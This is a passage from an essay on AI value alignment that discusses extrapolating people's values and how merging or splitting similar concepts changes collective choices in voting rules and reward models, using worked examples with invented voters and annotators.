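Warmth is easy to rescue because it always had a real cause. If there are no souls, the soul is more like caloric, the fluid scientists once believed heat was. Someone who valued caloric could look for the most similar fluid in the new physics, perhaps electricity, or they could go back to the feeling of warmth that had made the theory attractive and ask what causes it. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a person who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. That person could despair, look for the nearest thing to God and obey that, or return to the moral feelings that came before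 the doctrine. Yudkowsky suggests that someone still confused about what to value might reasonably find the last option the most appealing.

Jonas could go back too, but it is unclear where that would lead. If he came to believe in souls because he sensed someone behind another person's eyes, his value would transfer to consciousness. If he instead learned the idea at his grandmother's funeral, where it expressed the respect his community owed her, his value would transfer to the customs by which a community treats someone as one of its own.

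It is also unclear how much of a person's moral thinking an AI should take apart. Arbital gives arguments on both sides. Many explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil, so an AI that preserved them all might never find agreement. But some of the best ones grew out of factual mistakes. For example, the belief that God created all souls equal helped inspire opposition to slavery. An AI that discarded every conclusion based on a belief in souls could discard that opposition too. The article leaves the question open and suggests that the answer may depend on which method produces results people can accept.

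### Extrapolating one person at a time

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal someone's values, has worked on concept extrapolation, which is extending a concept learned in familiar situations to new ones where features that used to occur together no longer do. For instance, breathing and consciousness usually occur together, but life support can keep an unconscious patient breathing.

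Armstrong argues that extrapolating values is a different problem from aggregating them. A developer could build an AI with limited power or impact that extrapolates values correctly without combining different people's values. He would start with a method that one person finds acceptable and then generalise it. He also thinks aggregation is easier in practice than the theoretical results suggest, because a developer can put everyone's utilities on a reasonable scale and add them up.

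A sceptic replied that many of the problems with aggregation may also arise within a single person whose values have been extrapolated, though he had not fully worked out the argument. For example, Jonas's sense that someone is present, his respect for funeral customs and his hope of seeing his grandmother again all supported his concern for the soul. If there are no souls, these three may favour different replacements for that concern. An AI that weighs them against one another is aggregating, even though it serves only Jonas.

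The separation does work in one respect, since an assistant for Jonas alone doesn't have to decide whether his concept matches Kira's. A hospital that serves both of them has to decide whether the concepts match and when to make that decision.

### The soul and consciousness in two orders

The hospital could match Jonas's and Kira's concepts today and then extrapolate the result, or extrapolate each person first and match what they end up with. Let $c$ be Jonas's concept of the soul. Let $E_J$ and $E_K$ be the processes that extrapolate Jonas's and Kira's concepts, and let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the mappings from his concepts to hers before and after extrapolation. The order makes no difference if

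$$m_1\big(E_J(c)\big)=E_K\big(m_0(c)\big)$$

Suppose the hospital matches concepts before extrapolating them, and uses only familiar cases, in which patients are likely to recover. Jonas and Kira agree about all of these cases, so the hospital maps Jonas's "soul" to Kira's "continuing consciousness". It then extrapolates that concept as Kira would, and we can assume hers stays the same. The result is continuing consciousness, whatever Jonas would have thought after losing his belief in souls.

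If the hospital extrapolates first, and there are no souls, the match depends on what becomes of Jonas's value:

| Jonas's value | Match with Kira's | Permanently unconscious patient | Conscious simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses | None | No claim either way | No claim either way |
| Passes to consciousness | Complete | Treatment can stop | Protect it |
| Passes to a social practice | Partial | Continue while the community treats the patient as a member | Protect it if the community accepts it as the same person |

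Matching concepts before extrapolating values gives the same result as matching them afterward only if the value transfers to consciousness. If the value disappears, matching first wrongly counts someone as a supporter of Kira's view. If it transfers to a social practice, matching first can count an opponent of her view as a supporter.

The hospital would make a better match today if it also asked about patients who will never wake up. It would then find that Jonas's concept has no counterpart in Kira's terms, so $m_0(c)$ doesn't exist and the hospital has to extrapolate his concept separately anyway. Matching first is therefore safest when people have already compared their concepts on cases where those concepts differ, and when the criterion of sameness is strict enough to rule out merging concepts based on familiar cases.

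Extrapolating first also has a serious drawback, because nobody can check the match. If an interviewer tells Jonas today that by "soul" he means consciousness, Jonas can disagree. But nobody can interview the Jonas who has spent years thinking about a world without souls, so an error in predicting him would look just like a discovery about his values.

The table also assumes that only Jonas's concept will change. If souls exist, Kira may be the one who has to reconsider. She might learn that a soul is what makes someone's consciousness continue from one day to the next, and then want to protect the unconscious patient as well. A hospital that treats "soul" as provisional and "consciousness" as settled therefore favors Kira before it has extrapolated anyone's values.

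Yudkowsky's idea of people growing up together suggests that two people, Jonas and Kira, could alternate between learning and comparing their concepts, revising them each time. They could correct a bad match along the way. But each comparison could also influence what they learned next, so if Kira were persuasive, she might lead Jonas to a concept he would not have reached by himself.

### Blending concepts

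In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed an alternative that doesn't depend on predicting what people will become. He notes that people usually define their goals in terms that depend on their beliefs. "Protect the soul" is meaningful to Jonas because of what he believes about souls. Goertzel therefore treats goals and beliefs as one package and searches for a new package that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the packages people actually have, and good evidence for its beliefs.

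Souls could stay in the package despite the evidence criterion if resemblance counts for more than evidence, but they could disappear if evidence counts for more. Goertzel favours factual accuracy but doubts that it should always override people's attitudes, because it is hard to tell how someone who had built their goals around a false belief would react to the truth. The result also depends on how the search measures resemblance between packages. Goertzel expects people to differ less about that measure than about their goals and beliefs, but if "soul" is close to "consciousness" by Kira's measure and far from it by Jonas's, the original dispute returns. He considers such adjustable settings an advantage and suspects that Yudkowsky's proposal would have as many if anyone specified it as precisely.

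According to Alignment Forum's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel clarified in a 2012 paper that the aim of aggregation is a conceptual blend, after some readers took it to mean an average. He took the term from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, who study how people combine ideas creatively. A griffin, for example, is a blend of an eagle and a lion, rather than an average of the two or just what they have in common, which would be little more than an animal with a head and a tail. *Coherent Blended Volition* adds that each person whose opinions go into the blend must approve it, and presents blending as an answer to doubts about whether people's extrapolated values would converge.

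Yudkowsky's AI would act only where wishes overlap, so it would protect the patients who will recover but not decide what to do about the others. A blend of Jonas's and Kira's concepts could cover both groups. They might agree to protect "a life that someone is living or that others are still sharing". Under that rule, the hospital would always treat patients who can recover consciousness, and would continue to treat the others for as long as their families wanted to care for them. Neither Jonas nor Kira had this concept before, but each might recognise part of their own in it.

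Blending makes concept mapping less important at the start, because the two concepts don't have to match, but more important at the end, because people may understand the blended concept differently. Jonas may approve the phrase because he thinks a family shares a life with the soul, and Kira because she expects few families to continue for long. They would then only appear to agree. The hospital could check for this with the same kinds of borderline cases that revealed their original disagreement.

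The same concepts can also be blended in many ways. An animal with a lion's head and an eagle's body combines the same two creatures as a griffin, and "a conscious life that deserves a proper farewell" combines Jonas's and Kira's concerns in a way that lets treatment stop. Requiring everyone's approval rules out blends that someone rejects, but it doesn't choose between those that remain. It also gives each person a veto, which may be reasonable for two people but would be hard to manage for a country.

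### Different paths to different concepts

A common objection to extrapolation is that the result depends on how it is done. A critic of coherent extrapolated volition collects many versions of this objection in the discussion under Oleg Trott's *Alignment*. One is that the order in which someone hears arguments, or their mood at the time, could affect which ones they come to trust. Another, from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that there is "no canonical way" to scale up a human, so whoever makes a person more intelligent or better informed has to choose how.

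Jonas might first hear an argument that consciousness does everything the soul was supposed to do, or he might first attend a funeral where nobody believes in souls but everyone finds the ceremony important. If the order determines what he comes to value in place of the soul, it also determines whether he matches Kira. Path-dependence can even separate people who start with the same concepts. If two people each make ten independent choices between two equally likely revisions, the chance that they make the same choice every time is 1 in 1,024.

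Goertzel reports a small piece of evidence from software. He started a reasoning system with inconsistent beliefs, then replaced them one at a time with beliefs that fitted the rest better. The system sometimes ended up far from its original beliefs, even though a consistent set lay close to them. He admits that this isn't quite the same as extrapolating a person, but it shows that a series of sensible corrections doesn't always lead to the nearest sensible position.

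Yudkowsky's notion of spread partly answers the objection. An AI that predicts several possible outcomes is supposed to leave the options open, and to stop if the outcomes are too chaotic. He accepts that enough spread would defeat the proposal. Participants in the discussion under *Alignment* defended more modest versions. One suggested choosing at random among the many futures that people would love. Another guessed that the results would be fairly stable for someone twice as intelligent who thought for ten times as long, and would become arbitrary only with much more extrapolation. Neither offered evidence, but limiting the extrapolation would at least keep the result closer to something Jonas could evaluate.

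Extrapolating someone's values also requires separating learning from other ways of changing a mind. According to LessWrong's account of extrapolated volition, what is right for a person depends on the mind they have now, so a pill that made them want to kill people would not make killing right. The account also excludes influences that would change someone's mind without giving them a reason, such as a pattern of moving pixels that hijacks the brain. A funeral that moves Jonas is a less clear case, and someone has to decide whether it teaches him what he valued all along or changes what he values.

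### Whose worldview survives

The AI's own concepts influence that decision. In Arbital's version, extrapolated people know everything the AI knows. If the AI's model of the world has no souls, no extrapolated person will believe in them, and the AI will choose the nearest substitute from its model. The process risks replacing Jonas's worldview with the AI's and presenting the result as his.

Goertzel makes a similar complaint by changing one of Yudkowsky's examples. In his version, Fred wants to marry Susie, and the AI works out that a more developed Fred would be disgusted by his reasons for wanting to. Goertzel would be "extremely wary" of any being that imposed such a conclusion on him, and suspects most people would agree. Fred could develop into many different people, and he might not accept any of them as himself. Even if the prediction is right, Goertzel thinks Fred loses something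 important by not finding out for himself.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this. He says that in everyday life, a helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He holds an AI to different standards, but its first task would be to ask which of a person's desires that person wants it to count. If the AI predicted that people would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, the attempt should fail early and harmlessly. He also considers having a "Last Judge" review the outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acts.

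His other defence is that extrapolation is neutral about facts. It gives everyone true information, so it doesn't threaten a believer who is right. If souls exist and the AI can discover this, Jonas keeps his value and Kira has to adjust. This is a good reply about whether souls exist, provided the AI is right. It doesn't help with what should replace the soul if there are none, because no further fact about the world makes consciousness a better successor than a social practice. And if souls leave no evidence either way, an AI that rejects them because that is the simpler theory has used its own standard for what to believe.

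The hospital can rely less on the AI's judgement by asking people about the possibility in advance. An interviewer could ask Jonas what he would want for a permanently unconscious patient if he became convinced that souls do not exist, and ask Kira what she would want if she became convinced that they do. Their answers would be guesses about themselves, and Jonas might refuse to consider the question. But if he answered, the hospital would learn which successor he favours while he could still object to its interpretation.

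## How merging and splitting concepts changes the collective choice

How an aggregator decides which people share a concept affects the later vote count, because it determines which answers are votes for the same thing.

The same answers can produce different winners depending on how a developer groups them. Suppose a developer asks 100 people what matters most to them in an AI assistant and adopts the most popular answer. Of the 100, 24 say that it "makes only sourced claims", 21 that it "admits uncertainty", 30 that it "is kind", and 25 that it "respects my choices". If the developer keeps the four answers separate, kindness wins with 30. If the developer treats sourced claims and admitting uncertainty as two descriptions of honesty, honesty wins with 45. If the developer also merges kindness and respect for choices into "consideration for the user", consideration wins with 55.

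### Clones

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with Tideman's run for class treasurer at age 12. His opponent was Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle got 12 and Charlotte got 11.

Tideman calls a group of two or more options, but not all the options, clones if no voter ranks an option outside the group between its members or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the group wins, or whether any particular option outside the group wins. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, fails this test. If Michelle's and Charlotte's supporters had each ranked the other girl second, Michelle would have won without Charlotte on the ballot.

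Instant-runoff voting passes. People rank all the options, and the rule repeatedly eliminates the one with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to the next option on each ballot, until one option has a majority. Suppose the 100 people rank the four priorities like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Sourced claims | Admits uncertainty | Kind | Respects choices |
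| 21 | Admits uncertainty | Sourced claims | Kind | Respects choices |
| 30 | Kind | Respects choices | Sourced claims | Admits uncertainty |
| 25 | Respects choices | Sourced claims | Admits uncertainty | Kind |

Everyone ranks the two kinds of honesty next to each other, so they are clones. The rule first eliminates "admits uncertainty", whose 21 votes go to "sourced claims" and bring it to 45. It then eliminates "respects choices", and "sourced claims" beats "kind" by 70 to 30. If the developer had merged the two kinds of honesty from the start, the merged option would have begun with 45 votes and also won by 70 to 30. Tideman argues that, in general, when the rule eliminates a clone, its votes pass to another clone while one remains, so the last clone ends up with the same votes however many clones there were.

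Instant-runoff voting has other faults, since it can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head, and ranking an option higher can make it lose. Tideman proposed a different rule, ranked pairs, which goes through the majority preferences between pairs of options, largest margin first, and skips any that contradict those already accepted. He showed that this rule is independent of clones at least almost always, and it also picks honesty here. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer prove that the single transferable vote, the family that includes instant-runoff voting, is the only runoff rule based on scoring that satisfies an independence-of-clones property.

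### Why related concepts are rarely clones

Suppose 21 people want an assistant to admit uncertainty, mainly because they dislike being lectured by a know-all. They might then rank kindness second and sourced claims third. After the first elimination, their votes would go to kindness, which would win with 51. If the developer had merged the two kinds of honesty and counted all 45 people as putting honesty first, honesty would still have won by 70 to 30. Its total would have included the votes of 21 people who prefer a kind assistant to a well-sourced one.

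A developer who merges the two variants of honesty must also decide where to rank "honesty" on a ballot that has kindness between them. Honesty wins if it takes the higher position, but if it takes the lower one, kindness gets 51 first choices and wins immediately.

People may also rank two options apart because they interpret the names differently. The 10 opponents in the invented vote on "truthful" would have put "accurate" near the top of a ballot and "truthful" near the bottom, although 40 others used "truthful" to mean "accurate". Conversely, options can be clones without being the same concept. If a ballot listed "divides money equally", "divides money by contribution" and "replies quickly", everyone who cares more about fairness than speed might rank the first two together. Those two rules would still conflict whenever people had done unequal amounts of work.

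*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) notes that perfect clones are rare in practice. It shows that near-clones, however close to perfect, can change the result of any rule that follows the majority when there are only two options. For example, suppose 50 people rank kindness first, admitting uncertainty second and sourced claims third, 50 rank them in the reverse order, and one person ranks admitting uncertainty first, sourced claims second and kindness third. Kindness and admitting uncertainty are next to each other on every ballot but one. If kindness is removed, admitting uncertainty beats sourced claims by 51 to 50, but if admitting uncertainty is removed, kindness loses to sourced claims by 51 to 50.

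This is a worst case because it depends on a near-tie. In the earlier example, sourced claims would still have won if 19 of the 21 had put kindness second. An aggregator who uses instant-runoff voting can therefore tolerate an imperfect match when the margin is large but needs a better one when the result is close.

### Reward models as Borda counts

Similar options can also affect a reward model, even though there is no ballot. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study comparisons that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity and, when a developer combines helpfulness and harmlessness data, the objective behind each label. They also mention annotators who interpret the instructions differently, so an annotator's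 understanding of "better" can count as hidden context.

Let $z$ be the hidden context and let $O(a,b,z)$ be 1 if someone in that context prefers response $a$ to $b$, 0 if they prefer $b$, and ½ if they are indifferent. The reward model learns only from the average over contexts:

$$p(a,b)=\sum_z \Pr(z)\,O(a,b,z),\qquad \mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

$\mathrm{BC}(a)$ is the Borda count of $a$, its average success against all the responses in the set $A$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the success rate that the scores predict for each response must equal its actual success rate, so

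$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose 100 annotators compare an honest, a kind and a respectful response to one prompt. Of these annotators, 45 take "better" to mean more honest, 30 take it to mean kinder, and 25 take it to mean more respectful of the user's choices. They rank the responses in the same order as the voters above ranked those qualities. The honest response beats the kind one by 70 to 30 and loses to the respectful one by 45 to 55, an average win rate of 57.5 per cent. The kind response averages 52.5 per cent and the respectful one 40 per cent. The honest response therefore gets the highest score, through what is in effect a vote on the meaning of "better" that the annotators didn't know they were taking part in.

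The count also doesn't measure how much each choice matters to the person making it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot which responses are more helpful. Most users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms poorer students. Some of the majority may have read "helpful" as "helpful to me". If the company had asked what would help applicants in general, those users might have chosen differently with the same values.

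Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that estimates a range of scores for each response, and use it to detect hidden context. When they trained one version on helpfulness comparisons alone, differences between responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 77 per cent for harmlessness alone and 53 per cent for the two combined. A similar drop could alert a developer that annotators are answering different questions, but it wouldn't show why.

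The Borda result is about an ideal case. In practice, one function has to score all responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple function of this kind can rank a response lower even when every annotator prefers it.

### Near-copies in training data

Borda counts are sensitive to clones because every option added to the list is another opponent for the rest. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of the respectful response, and annotators choose between the two versions at random. The honest response now faces two opponents that it narrowly loses to, while the kind response faces two that it beats easily:

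| Response | Average success before | Average success after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 57.5% | 53.3% |
| Kind | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| Respectful (each version) | 40.0% | 43.3% |

The kind response now scores highest only because the data contain a second version of the least successful response. Reward models are especially exposed to this problem because chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

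Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting is not robust to approximate clones, and they propose a weighted version that is. Each response $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of all possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The fitted scores then rank responses by a weighted success rate:

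$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,p(x\succ y)$$

where $p(x\succ y)$ is how often annotators prefer $x$ to $y$. If the two versions of the respectful response share the weight that one had before, the honest response leads again.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting gave romance the highest average score. When they added near-copies to the data, art scored highest instead, while the weighted scores hardly changed. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

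The method needs a measure of distance between responses, usually from a language model's embeddings, and it assumes that every annotator scores nearby responses similarly. Procaccia and colleagues suggest that an approximate clone might be a response with one adjective replaced by a synonym. For most people, "the hill is sacred" and "the hill is revered" may be near-copies, but for Grace they are different claims. The distance measure therefore contains an implicit concept mapping, and the weighting that relies on it may treat two people's concepts as one without anyone having decided that they are.

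Halpern and colleagues also describe maximal lotteries, which pick a response at random, with probabilities set so that annotators would not prefer any other choice on average. In the example, annotators prefer the honest response to the kind one, the kind one to the respectful one, and the respectful one to the honest one. The maximal lottery picks the honest response 50 per cent of the time, the respectful one 40 per cent and the kind one 10 per cent. An exact copy of the respectful response would only split that 40 per cent with the original, but approximate copies can still change the lottery.

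### Options for partial matches

When two concepts partly overlap, the developer can merge them, keep them separate, adopt a shared core with variants, or let the assistant behave differently with different users.

| Treatment | Result for the 100 people | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Honesty wins with 45 first choices | Some of the 45 don't get what they meant |
| Keep apart | Kindness wins with 30 first choices | Related options split their support |
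| Shared core with variants | Honesty wins, then a further vote chooses its form | The result can depend on who takes part in the further vote |
| Vary by user | Each person gets their own first priority | Some decisions have to be the same for everyone |

The two kinds of honesty might share the core "never states as fact what it cannot support". If only the 45 people who put honesty first vote on its form, sourced claims beat admitting uncertainty 24 to 21. If everyone votes, and the 30 supporters of kindness prefer admitting uncertainty while the 25 supporters of choice prefer sourced claims, admitting uncertainty wins 51 to 49. Restricting the vote gives the decision to those who care most about honesty, but the result affects everyone.

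A system that behaves differently for each user avoids a collective choice. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a latent variable for each user and makes the reward model's scores depend on it. This works for the tone of a conversation, but a planning tool cannot give Grace and Hugo different permits for the same hill. For shared decisions, *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate goals and looks for behaviour that cannot be improved for one group without making it worse for another. Many behaviours usually meet that condition, so someone still has to choose among them.

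Researchers working on value system aggregation try to combine people's priorities and their interpretations of values. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) defines a value by how strongly it supports or opposes each action in a context, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a value system as a set of values ranked by importance. In the paper's example, two people both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control. A combined system would rank security first, but its interpretation of security may suit neither of them.

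The result also depends on how the rule treats outliers. Abia and colleagues describe a family of rules that choose the system $v$ with the smallest total distance from the individual systems $v_i$:

$$\arg\min_v\Big(\sum_i d(v,v_i)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Suppose 70 people rate gun ownership at 0.9 by their own concepts of security, and 30 rate it at −0.9 by theirs. For this judgement alone, $p = 1$ gives the majority's 0.9, and $p = 2$ gives the average, 0.36. As $p$ grows towards infinity, the result approaches 0, halfway between the two groups. The combined system would then rank security first but be neutral on guns.

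Abia and colleagues suggest leaving a value out when people's interpretations are too far apart, producing a separate consensus for each cluster of interpretations, or splitting a value such as security into "public security" and "private security". Splitting gives each group a concept it recognises, but in a plurality vote it also divides the support for security, as happened with honesty. An aggregator who splits a value therefore also has to reconsider the voting rule.

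### Merging whole ontologies

Concepts are connected, so an aggregator may need to merge many of them at once. Daniele Porello and Ulle Endriss have treated ontology merging as a problem of social choice, in which people contribute statements about how concepts are related and a rule selects the statements for a common ontology. Majority voting is an obvious candidate for the rule, but it can produce contradictions even when everyone is consistent:

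| | A white lie is a lie | Every lie is dishonest | A white lie is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts two statements and rejects a third that follows from them. The aggregator could let people vote only on the first two and deduce the third, but then an assistant would treat white lies as dishonest against the wishes of Ben and Cara. It could instead keep the verdict on white lies and drop one of the general statements, but each has two supporters, so the votes don't determine which to drop. Ben and Cara agree about white lies for different reasons, and a procedure that builds the common ontology from general statements can lose that agreement.

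Voting on statements also assumes that Ana, Ben and Cara use "lie" and "dishonest" in the same way. If Ben counts any false statement as a lie and Cara counts only harmful ones, they have not actually disagreed about whether every lie is dishonest. An aggregator who separates the two senses of "lie" would find fewer contradictions, but would also have a larger ontology and less support for each statement.

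### Acceptable answers lost in pooling

Pooling can also discard answers that most people would accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either year can be reasonable, depending on what someone means by the country's independence, but a procedure that keeps one winning response would teach an assistant only one of them.

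Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Three people judged each prompt, and each marked three responses separately as acceptable or not. In 70 per cent of cases, the person accepted more than one response. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two of the three responses each had majority support. The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for majority-supported responses that a single-winner procedure would discard.

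The 79 per cent figure shows that people found many responses acceptable, but not that the responses reflected different worldviews. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support.

The written explanations are better evidence of whether people have different concepts. For a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate practice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business communication. Since those two accepted both, even these answers may not come from people with different concepts.

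The researchers didn't train a reward model, which would score every response instead of keeping only the winner. Later training can still make lower-scoring responses rare. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can make it look as if people want one answer, because it always produces a winner. Asking which responses are acceptable would also have helped with the 100 people. If most of them would accept either kind of honesty, the developer could safely merge the two concepts for this purpose, even if they remain different.

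### Who draws the map

Tideman split Michelle's vote on purpose. A developer who wants kindness to win could split honesty's vote by listing two kinds of honesty. Whether splitting hurts or helps honesty depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, it lets kindness win. Under Borda, it raises the average success of "sourced claims" from 57.5 to 64.7 per cent, because nearly everyone ranks "sourced claims" above "admits uncertainty". Whoever decides which concepts to merge or split can therefore influence the result more easily if they also know the voting rule.

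Participants have a similar opportunity. In a plurality vote, the groups of 24 and 21 would gain by saying that they mean the same thing, whether or not they do. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the model. If a developer uses participants' reports to decide which concepts to merge, participants may also have a reason to misreport their concepts.

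Voting on each statement separately, as on Polis, removes some of this incentive. Tideman notes that when voters can approve as many options as they like, perfect clones don't hurt one another as long as each voter approves all of them or none. But a constitution has room for many principles, so an idea with five wordings can take five places. Huang and colleagues merged statements by hand for this reason. Other projects have used language models for similar tasks, such as removing duplicate values cards and grouping terms for Annotator Policy Models.

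The people or models who merge concepts may not notice distinctions that matter to a minority. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little part in shaping society's shared concepts. Her best-known example is women who suffered sexual harassment before it had a name. They could not easily describe the wrong to an employer, and some struggled to understand it themselves.

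Grace's position is different because she and her church have a well-developed concept of the sacred, but she cannot use it to object if the planning tool's map contains only "revered". Chua and colleagues describe a similar harm when pooling removes a minority's way of judging answers from the training data. If 5 of 100 people use "sacred" as Grace does and the developer counts them under "revered", the count for "revered" rises by five and the result looks more inclusive than it is.

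Counting people's words as they stand, without merging any, also favours some groups over others, because it rewards those that share a vocabulary, such as members of an organised campaign or speakers of the majority language. People who came to the same idea separately and describe it in different ways split their vote. Kindness won the plurality vote because its 30 supporters used one phrase, while the 45 who wanted honesty used two. A developer who merges nothing is therefore still choosing how to map words to concepts, by treating every difference in wording as a difference in meaning.

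The developer can at least make the choice open to challenge by fixing the map before seeing the votes, publishing it, and repeating the count under other plausible maps. Tideman's definition also suggests asking the people whose answers might be merged for their second choice. The 24 who want sourced claims would choose between an assistant that admits uncertainty and one that is kind, and the 21 who want admitted uncertainty would choose between one that sources its claims and one that is kind. If nearly all of them choose the other kind of honesty, merging their votes is reasonable. If many choose kindness, the developer should keep the two answers separate and use each person's ranking to decide where their vote goes next.
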